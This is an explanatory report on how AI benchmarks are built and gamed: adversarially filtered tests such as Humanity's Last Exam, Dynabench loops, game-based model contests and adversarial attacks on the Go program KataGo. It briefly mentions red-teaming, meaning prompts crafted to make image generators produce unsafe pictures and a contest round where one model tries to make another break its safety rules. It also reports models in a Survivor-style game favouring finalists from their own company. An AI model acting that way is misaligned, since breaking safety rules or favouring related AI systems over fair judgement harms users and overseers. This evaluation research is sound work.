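A similar pattern appears in tests that people wrote to fool a model. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models did no better than guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly did better. RoBERTa, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance. The evidence is thinner here, though, because the tests were written against only two of the study's 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa.

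All 18 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer systems. Phang and colleagues don't reject adversarial tests, but they advise researchers to try them on many models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once, which might spread the disadvantage more fairly, though they expect this would still leave too many disputed questions.

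### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to replace academic tests that leading models had saturated. They offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions, and nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organizers tested each submission on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A question with a short written answer went to human reviewers only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question went to reviewers only if the models together did no better than chance.

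Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, two rounds of human review then produced 2,700 public questions and a private set. The makers later removed errors that outsiders had reported, along with questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and settled on 2,500 public questions in April 2025.

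The best initial score on the full set was 8.0%, by o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are partly by design. More than 80% of submissions were screened out, in most cases because at least one model had answered correctly. So the models that scored so low on the finished exam had, between them, solved most of what the experts submitted. The submission figure counts attempts, and experts could revise a question and try again, so it doesn't measure exactly what the models knew.

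A model could score above zero on questions it had already failed, since its answers vary between attempts and it can guess on multiple-choice questions. Scores from models that weren't used to filter the questions are more useful evidence. Grok 2 scored only 3.0%, below o1, and the slightly later o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. If the exam had mainly targeted weaknesses specific to the filter models, other models should have scored much higher. Grok 2 may have been a weaker model, but the results suggest that the questions were hard for that whole generation.

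The selection also complicates the exam's finding that early models were far too confident in their answers. Each model had to state its confidence, and Scale Labs takes the overconfidence as strong evidence that the models make things up. Suppose a model is 90% confident on every question and gets 90% of them right, so its confidence is justified. On a test made only of the questions it got wrong, it would still be 90% confident but score 0%. Some of the measured overconfidence must therefore come from choosing questions that models had got wrong, although this doesn't as easily explain overconfidence in models that weren't used to filter the questions.

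#### The disputed answers

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own literature-searching agent and human experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos links the errors to the rule that leading models had to fail a question for it to be accepted. Weak checking made the problem worse. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check its accuracy in full.

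Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with fewer of the answers, 15.4% in the exam as a whole and 18% in a health-focused subset. The second figure rises to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer. Part of the gap between the two groups' figures therefore comes from deciding how much dissent makes an answer wrong.

Even a fairly low error rate among the submissions could have produced figures like these. About one submission in 5.4 passed the filter. If every question with a wrong stored answer passed because the models' answers didn't match it, the filter would have multiplied the share of wrong answers by 5.4, turning an error rate of 3%, for example, into about 16%. Human review should then have lowered that rate, but reviewers with a few minutes per question could catch only some of the errors.

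*HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a fuller attempt to repair the exam. Its reviewers confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct and revised another 1,143, leaving about 690 in neither group. Some revisions corrected wrong answers, while others fixed ambiguous questions or explanations that didn't match the answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. Faults in the questions had therefore lowered scores, though clearer wording may also have made some questions easier.

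The exam's makers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections from outside experts. In its September 2026 release, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private reserve. Scale Labs says researchers can move to this version when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which errors in the test keep scores from rising further. A separate version, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half test reasoning and half test knowledge.

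#### From 8% to 74.2%

Scores on the original exam have risen quickly. In early 2025, o1 scored 8.0% without tools. Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Some of the gain from o1 to Claude Fable 5.2 may come from the tools. Models may also have seen some of the public questions in training.

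The starting point also exaggerates the change, because the filter had pushed the early models' scores close to zero. The rise from 8% therefore doesn't mean that models became nine times as good at expert questions. But Grok 2's 3.0% suggests that a newer model gets only a limited advantage from having different weaknesses, so models have clearly become much better at questions they used to get wrong.

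It is harder to say how much higher scores can go. If all of the 15.4% of answers that experts dispute were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%, so 74.2% would already be close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results, which were run without tools, but that score can't be compared directly with scores on the original because the questions are different. Even a near-perfect score would cover only questions with short, checkable answers, and Scale Labs cautions that it wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research independently.

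## Does collecting a model's failures in repeated rounds keep a benchmark useful?

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly, partly because the questions stayed largely the same while the models improved. Researchers at Facebook and several universities had earlier built a website, Dynabench, to avoid this problem by collecting new failures from each new model.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turns the method used for Adversarial NLI into a continuing loop. People try to fool the current model, and researchers add the checked results to the data for the next model. The three existing rounds of Adversarial NLI became the starting data for one of Dynabench's first four tasks. The other three were answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

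The loop also provides a new kind of score, the rate at which people fool the model. In the hate speech task, trained analysts fooled the model less often as it improved over four rounds. The last model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test, so it had learnt more than how to handle the analysts' own examples.

Kiela and colleagues expected several objections. A changing test makes scores hard to compare over time, but they point out that translation researchers already accept this, since their main contest uses new texts every year. Each checked example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary datasets, though the extra cost could be worthwhile if the test lasts longer. New models might also lose what earlier rounds had taught, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round as well as on good static tests. They also argue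 that people will eventually find and fix any bias a model has.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its tests of AI hardware, later took over Dynabench. By then, according to MLCommons, the site's more than 1,800 registered users had contributed over 500,000 examples. Some later projects used Dynabench without the original loop. BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, used it to receive entries and host leaderboards, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) stayed closer to the original idea, with a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page names Dynabench as its working group's platform and lists finding a sustainable funding model among the group's aims.

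### How much the loop can guarantee

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out mathematically whether models must keep improving as the rounds continue. By "distribution" they mean a collection of cases, each with a weight, such as how often it occurs. Let *D* be the distribution of all the cases that matter, and *D*₀ the ordinary data at the start. Each round *t* has three steps.

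1. Developers fit a model, *h*ₜ, to the current distribution, *D*ₜ. The error rate ε is the largest share of *D*ₜ that the model may get wrong.
2. Testers find the cases in *D* that *h*ₜ gets wrong. Call the distribution of these failures *F*ₜ.
3. The organisers mix the original data and all the failures so far in equal parts:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = mix(*D*₀, *F*₀, *F*₁, …, *F*ₜ).

At the end, all the models vote on each case. The theory assumes that every case has two possible answers, that the stored answers are correct, and that some model could get everything right.

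If each model fits its data perfectly, ε is 0 and three models are enough. The second model's data includes every case the first got wrong, so it gets those cases right. The third gets right every case that either of the first two got wrong. No two models are ever wrong about the same case, so the majority vote is always right.

In practice, a model still makes some errors after fitting. If *D*₀ matches *D*, the first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all cases. These failures make up half of the second model's data. If the second model gets a fraction ε of that data wrong, and all its errors fall in that half, it repeats a fraction 2ε of the first model's failures. The two models are therefore wrong on the same cases at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of the time.

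The third model's data has three equal parts, so it can repeat at most 3ε of either earlier model's failures. It shares at most 3ε² with the first model. The second model may be wrong on up to 2ε of all cases, so the third shares at most 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with it. The vote fails only where at least two models do, which gives

error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

This bound is of order ε², so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. The bound is higher if the original data differs from *D*.

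Shirali and colleagues also studied a two-level design. The organisers run three rounds and combine the three resulting models into one by vote. Testers collect the combined model's failures, and the organisers add them to the data for another three rounds. The organisers repeat this once more, then combine the three combined models by another vote. The error bound is then of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues proved that the design can't guarantee ε⁴, the order that would result if each level squared the error.

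| Design | Models fitted | Bound on error | ε = 0.1, ignoring constants | ε = 0.1, with constants | ε = 0.01, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | ε | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Three rounds and a vote | 3 | 11ε² | 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| Two levels of votes | 9 | 543ε³ | 0.1% | 54.3% | 0.054% |

When ε is 0.1, the guarantees for both voting designs, with constants included, are worse than the 10% for a single model. Leaving out the constants makes each design look ten times better than the one before. The actual errors may be much lower, but the theory guarantees an improvement only when the models already fit their data well. The two-level guarantee is better than the three-round one only if ε is below about 2%.

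### Why more rounds may not help

Collecting a model's failures may bring no further progress after three rounds. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error stays at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds follow and however the organisers weight the data and the votes.

The proof constructs a series of models that all share a few mistakes. With ε = 0.1, suppose each model gets 2.5% of all cases wrong, including the same 0.125% that every other model gets wrong. Those shared cases make up 5% of each set of failures. The next model can get them wrong again, make new mistakes elsewhere, and still stay under its 10% limit. Voting can't correct the shared mistakes because every model gives the same wrong answer.

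A new model can forget earlier rounds in a similar way. After 20 rounds, the data has 21 equal parts, so each round's failures make up less than 5% of it. The model can fail on everything from one early round without exceeding the 10% limit. Keeping old failures in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that later models will handle them. Testing each round separately would reveal the loss, which an average over all rounds could hide.

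Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and on SNLI to see whether it also stalls outside the proof. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error of the vote still levelled off above zero, over 100 runs on the pictures and 50 on the text. The models had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, so the simulations don't show where larger models would stop improving.

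Wrong labels pile up in any set of failures, and they make matters worse because the loop adds them to the next round's data. Suppose 5% of the cases have random labels and ε is 0.01. Any model will disagree with about half of those labels, which produces failures on 2.5% of all cases. Genuine mistakes add at most 1%, so at least 71% of the failures come from randomly labelled cases. Once the organisers mix the failures equally with the original data, randomly labelled cases make up at least 38% of the next round's data. Developers would then be fitting their models to a lot of noise. Human checks can remove some of these cases, but the theory doesn't include that step.

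### Twenty rounds and one round

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of adversarial data collection with crowd workers. To keep it affordable, they used only ten passages and a yes-or-no question, whether a hypothesis followed from the passage. They compared three groups of workers. One group wrote hypotheses without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which 6,900 to 7,700 remained after other workers checked them.

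The researchers then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on about 1,000 new hypotheses that experts had written about the same passages. The experts wrote without a model, so the test's design didn't favour either adversarial method. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data worked best. By round 20, the data from the retrained-model group gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the ordinary data. The data written against the unchanging model gave a result between the two. People scored 93.2%.

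The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, another language model, which the workers hadn't been trying to fool. It reached 85.8% with the data from the retrained-model group and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the adversarial hypotheses were more varied and complex, so a small number was hard to learn from but a large number covered more of the task. Each adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

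A larger experiment, which ran for only one round, gave a less favourable result. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages, and those trying to fool a model earned 15 cents for each success.

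Training on the adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on three of them when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. On 12 tests from other sources, however, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 and raised scores by more than ten points on six. One exception was DROP, which its makers had also built adversarially.

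Kaushik and colleagues separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. They trained some models only on questions that had fooled BERT or ELECTRA, and others on a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written. Models trained on the random sample usually did better, even on the earlier adversarial tests. Keeping only the failures had narrowed the range of questions. Each validation set had 1,130 questions. In the ordinary set, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the set that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so workers had less reason to ask about them.

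Wallace and colleagues think one round was too few for the benefits to appear. Their own results support this, since ordinary data also gave better results in their first four rounds. But the experiments also differed in how much data they collected per passage and what they tested on. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 usable hypotheses per passage and tested on the same ten passages. In the other study, the BERT training sets had about three questions per passage, and the researchers tested on unfamiliar material. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside tests, models trained on the three kinds of data performed similarly, and none did noticeably better than the starting model. So 20 rounds improved accuracy on familiar passages, but neither study found a general gain on unfamiliar material.

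Accuracy in the long experiment kept rising after round three, which is consistent with the theory. Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stop there, not that it must. They also measured the vote of all the models so far, while Wallace and colleagues measured a single model trained on all the data.

### When nobody retrains the model

All of this work concerns models that researchers refit to the collected data, but evaluators usually test today's general-purpose models without refitting them. HLE-Rolling, for example, replaces easy questions with harder ones without retraining the models it tests. Even if a developer trains on published failures, those failures are a tiny part of the training data, and the developer doesn't normally combine the model with its predecessors in a vote. The ε² and ε³ bounds therefore can't predict how long a modern benchmark will last or how well its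 scores will reflect capability.

Wrong labels and gaps in coverage are more likely to carry over, because they come from selecting questions that a model fails and don't depend on retraining. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on ordinary questions as well as adversarial ones.

The rate at which people fool a model is also hard to use as a measure of progress. In the 20-round experiment, this rate varied from round to round even for the model that never changed, because some workers were better at fooling it than others. A fair comparison of two models would need the same testers, or testers assigned at random, with equal time and pay.

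Dynabench began with tasks where checkers could easily tell whether an answer was wrong. General-purpose models also write essays, advice and long explanations, which may have no single correct answer. Kiela and colleagues suggested turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions or asking the person who wrote the prompt whether the answer was good enough. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether the model can write the answer itself, and a prompt writer who earns a bonus for each failure has a reason to reject good answers.

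## What can be learnt by testing a model against a live opponent?

The rules of a game determine who has won, so testers don't need anyone to judge essays, or an answer key that a developer could leak or a model could memorise. The difficulty also rises with the strength of the opponent, so a model that wins every game this month may lose to a stronger opponent next month. A fixed test can't measure further improvement once a model has a perfect score.

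Both advantages have limits. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a game can no longer show which model is better once they have all mastered it. Developers can also train a model for one game, and a model can memorise openings and tactics that usually work.

### From wins to ratings

To compare many competitors, evaluators usually turn wins and losses into ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number, *s*, for its strength, and predicts that

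P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of their games. Evaluators choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses the same strengths as ratings, *R*, so that only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 100-point lead has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) chance of winning, or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. Leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes use the same formula.

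*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) used Elo ratings to compare models as programmers. Each model writes a program that plays a game for it, such as poker or a tank battle. In every round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its program, the two programs compete, and both models receive the logs. A model can't see its opponent's code, and it keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote in its own files. Eight models from 2025 took part, and every pair played ten 15-round tournaments in each of six games, 1,680 in total.

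Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an overall rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. A lead of 29 points means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 should beat GPT-5 about 54% of the time, but that figure is a poor prediction for individual games such as poker and Core War. In poker, GPT-5 led by 351 points, which implies that it would win 88% of tournaments between the two. In Core War, where programs try to disable each other in a simulated computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 442 points, which implies that it would win 93%.

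The repeated rounds also show how a model performs after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those immediately after a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to rethink a failing strategy. Some of the drop would occur even if losing had no effect on how a model played, because a model loses most often to strong opponents and in games it plays badly, and its next round is against the same opponent in the same game.

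### Persuasion, elimination and chess

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation and then makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay. The players then vote in secret, and the one with the most votes is eliminated. The last two players make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to avoid elimination without alienating the players who will later choose the winner.

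Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and rated them with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two players, in which a model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone in the game. GPT-5.5 came first with a strength of 5.64, GPT-5.2 second with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex third with 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players in a game were equally good. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 played against five models of strength 1, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 41% chance of winning, GPT-5.2 about 23% and each of the others about 7%. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 played alone, GPT-5.5 would have about a 64% chance, which is a lead of roughly 100 Elo points.

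The formula doesn't account for bias in the voting. When the two finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other models to vote for a finalist from their own company. The effect was largest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and Murphy found no clear effect for Anthropic's. Since 11 of the 49 models were OpenAI's, this bias may have raised the ratings of OpenAI's models. It doesn't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both are OpenAI models. Murphy also notes that the models received no reward for winning, so they might behave differently when something is at stake.

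Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, borrowed from another television show, *Squid Game*. They put 52 models through six elimination rounds and ran the whole contest 20 times:

1. A model works through a long task and must stop whenever it receives an interruption, then produce a security code according to a rule.
2. It rewrites a badly organised program without failing a single test.
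3. Teams of three models debate each other with a limited number of words.
4. One model writes questions that it expects its opponent to get wrong, and adjusts them after each result.
5. Models cross a bridge by choosing between two panels at each step, one of them safe, and learn from the mistakes of those ahead.
6. One model tries to make another break its safety rules.

Later rounds get harder when stronger models survive. But the first round, which involves no opponent, eliminated a larger share of the models than any other round except the last. Elimination also magnifies small differences. Each of the 20 turns has a 40% chance of an interruption, so a model faces about eight. A model that produces the right code 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of surviving all eight. If it is eliminated this way, we learn nothing about how well it debates.

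Chen and colleagues found that the results had little relation to scores on static benchmarks. They argue that the contest measures something those benchmarks don't. Luck could also weaken the relation, particularly on the bridge, where the model in front has to guess.

In Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind launched with the data-science site Kaggle in August 2025, models play each other at familiar games, starting with chess. The public watched a knockout tournament, but the rankings came from a much larger set of games in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers later said, in a statement quoted by Chessdom, that the first chess ranking used more than 40. Ignoring draws, chance alone can easily move a result between two equal players by 15 percentage points over 40 games,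 about as much as a 100-point Elo lead would. Over 100 games, the margin falls to about 10 points. Ratings are somewhat more precise because they also use each model's results against everyone else.

In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers must work out through discussion which players are secretly werewolves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf at that time.

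### The attacks on KataGo

All these contests measure how well models do against opponents that are trying to play well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learnt by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's estimates with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches longer.

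The attacking program learnt by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones once it was winning. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first attack that worked led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the attack lost all 1,000 of its next games.

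When they trained a new attacker against the corrected program, it found a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked on KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
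|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, a move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but its strategy can also beat superhuman programs other than KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learnt the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

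#### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that occur during the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new attackers against each one.

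| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally recapture | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against a changing attacker | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
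| Same defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A new Go program with a different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence works much like Dynabench's loop. The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, then trained the next attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version had learnt to beat all the earlier attackers. It still lost to new attackers that used a ring of a slightly different shape, although human players find these variants no harder to deal with.

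KataGo's average ability, measured against ordinary opponents, is far above human level, but its worst-case ability, measured against the opponent best able to exploit it, turned out to be very poor. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The average is enough for someone who wants a practice partner, but anyone betting money on KataGo against a stranger needs to know the worst case, because the stranger may have studied the program.

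Anyone can make a model score 0% by testing it only on examples it has already got wrong, as Bowman pointed out about language tests. The result in Go is stronger evidence of a weakness because the attacker starts from an empty board and makes only legal moves. It has to cause the failure while KataGo is choosing moves to win, and it can do so repeatedly.

### Why a rating depends on who else plays

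Elo ratings are only relative. If every model improved by the same amount, all the ratings would stay the same. GPT-5's rating of 1599 in CodeClash's poker games cannot be compared with a chess player's rating of 1599, and neither can be compared with the rating of more than 3700 that Chessdom reports for the chess engine Stockfish.

Evaluators can keep the scale constant by including opponents whose strength doesn't change. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses chess engines of known strength to place language models on the scale of a popular chess site. Yang and colleagues made ladders of programs written by people, 58 for one game and 264 for Core War, and had models try to beat them one after another. No model reached the end of either ladder. Fixed opponents let evaluators measure progress over time, but they have a ceiling, as static benchmarks do, because a later model may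 beat them all.

A single rating also fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If each of these win rates is 70%, each model wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, or 50% overall. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and more games won't correct it. Ratings based on only the first two results would also mislead. On the Elo scale, a 70% win rate is a lead of 147 points, so A would be 294 points ahead of C and expected to win 84% of their games, when it actually wins 30%.

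The ranking can then depend on who enters. Add two more models that play exactly like B, and let every pair play equally often:

| Model | Results against the other four | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% against each of three B-type models, 30% against C | 60% |
| Each B-type model | 30% against A, 70% against C, 50% against the other two | 50% |
| C | 30% against each of three B-type models, 70% against A | 40% |

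A now comes first and C last, although C still beats A 70% of the time and no model has changed. A company could produce this effect unintentionally by entering several versions of the same model.

The attacks on KataGo created a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker. In a league of KataGo, the attacker and 98 amateurs, KataGo would win about 99% of its games and the attacker very few. Ratings based on those results would predict that KataGo would easily beat the attacker, although it would nearly always lose. Wang and colleagues consider the cycle surprising because earlier research had suggested that cycles become rare among very strong players. Evaluators can make any cycles visible by publishing the win rate for every pair of players alongside the ratings.

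### Does skill at a game carry over to other work?

Kelly argues that mastering a range of games shows that a system has a range of mental skills, and that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation an AI assistant needs at work. The games do require such skills, but a model could also win a game through tactics that are useless outside it. KataGo is an extreme case, since it plays Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else.

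Results from chess suggest that benchmark scores are only loosely related to performance against an opponent, even for general-purpose models. In late 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* placed GPT-6 Astra 11th with a rating of 1996, followed by the roughly year-old Gemini 3 Pro with 1963. Claude Fable 5.2 came 14th with 1867, despite its high score on Humanity's Last Exam. The order is uncertain because Claude Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games, and its rating could plausibly have been anywhere from 1637 to 2098. Still, a year of rapid progress elsewhere had made little visible difference to chess ratings.

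CodeClash is closer to real work because its models write and maintain software. Yet GPT-5 was far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of its games and far behind in another, so success at one kind of competitive programming doesn't reliably predict success at another. A single rating also may not show why a model wins, so *Poker Arena* measures nine aspects of poker play, such as how well a model sizes its bets. An employer choosing a model by its game rating would first want evidence that higher-rated models do the job better.

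### Comparing the effort needed to find a failure

Language tasks usually have no winner, but testers can still compete to make systems fail. Bowman and Dahl object to building benchmarks from one model's mistakes, but they see a place for adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. They suggest holding these occasionally, alongside frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark.

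Suppose testers spend 100 hours on each of two systems and find 40 valid failures in one and 10 in the other. Finding a failure takes an average of 2.5 hours in the first system and 10 hours in the second. Testers look for each system's own weaknesses, so neither gains an unfair advantage from questions chosen to defeat the other. Like comparisons of how often people fool models on Dynabench, this one is fair only if the organisers assign testers at random. They also need independent checkers to validate the failures, as in Adversarial NLI, because ambiguous questions could make a system look weak. The time it takes to find a failure doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet one.

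In Go, Tseng and colleagues measure effort by the computing power needed to train a winning attacker. By this measure, how strong the nine-round defence looks depends on how long the defended program searches. At 256 search steps per move, a new attacker won more than 60% of its games after about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 steps, the new attacker won only 4% after 1,401 days, but the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 42% even at 65,536 steps. The least computing used by any successful attack so far is therefore only an upper limit on the effort needed to beat a system, and a better method of attack can lower it.

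## Do questions written after a model was trained prevent memorised answers?

Evaluators who want to rule out memorised answers take new questions from contests or recent publications, generate variants with programs, or ask about events that haven't happened yet.

Evaluators also have to know when the model's training ended. The cutoff date a developer gives usually refers to the bulk text from the first and longest stage of training, and later stages can add newer material. It is safer to count only questions that appeared after the model's release.

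### Question sets that someone keeps renewing

*LiveBench* (2025) covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Its makers add questions every month based on new datasets, scientific papers, news articles and film synopses, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores. They include only questions with an objectively correct answer, so a program can mark the replies. No model scored above 70% when the benchmark came out. Each release has a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, so scores from the same release are comparable, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page.

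LiveCodeBench takes its contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* explains that the benchmark records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can leave out those that a model may have seen. The model writes a Python program, and the harness runs it on hidden test cases.

Problem dates help rule out memorised answers only while somebody keeps adding new problems. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench has more than 1,000 problems, dated from May 2023 to 2025, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026). A model trained in 2026 could have seen every one, so for the newest models the set had become an ordinary static benchmark. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and the top 21 models were within four points. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

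SWE-rebench (2026) applies the same idea to real software. An automated system finds recent code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and turns them into repair tasks with tests. Users of the leaderboard choose which period the tasks come from, and a result is marked in red if any task is older than the model's release. GPT-5.4, for example, came out on March 5, 2026, so its result on the February tasks is marked in red, although its training had probably ended before those tasks appeared.

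The February set had 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, GPT-5.2 came second with 64.4%, and the tenth entry scored 60.0%. A different set of 57 tasks would typically move a score by about six points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth. The ranking is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because an easier set would raise every model's score.

Claude Opus 4.6 had scored only 51.7% on 48 tasks from January, according to the news site AI-Radar. The model was the same, but the tasks were different. The organisers had also lifted a limit of 80 steps and begun giving models the names of some functions that the hidden tests call, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

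### Predicting new text

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measure how well a model predicts newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, instead of asking it questions. The method suits base models, which have learnt to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions.

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, because a program can give short codes to whatever the model considers likely. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. One with a probability of 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The compression rate is

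CR = 100 × (total bits for all tokens) / (8 × number of bytes in the text).

A text of 1,000 bytes normally takes up 8,000 bits. If the model's predictions would shrink it to 480 bits, the compression rate is 6%, and a lower rate is better.

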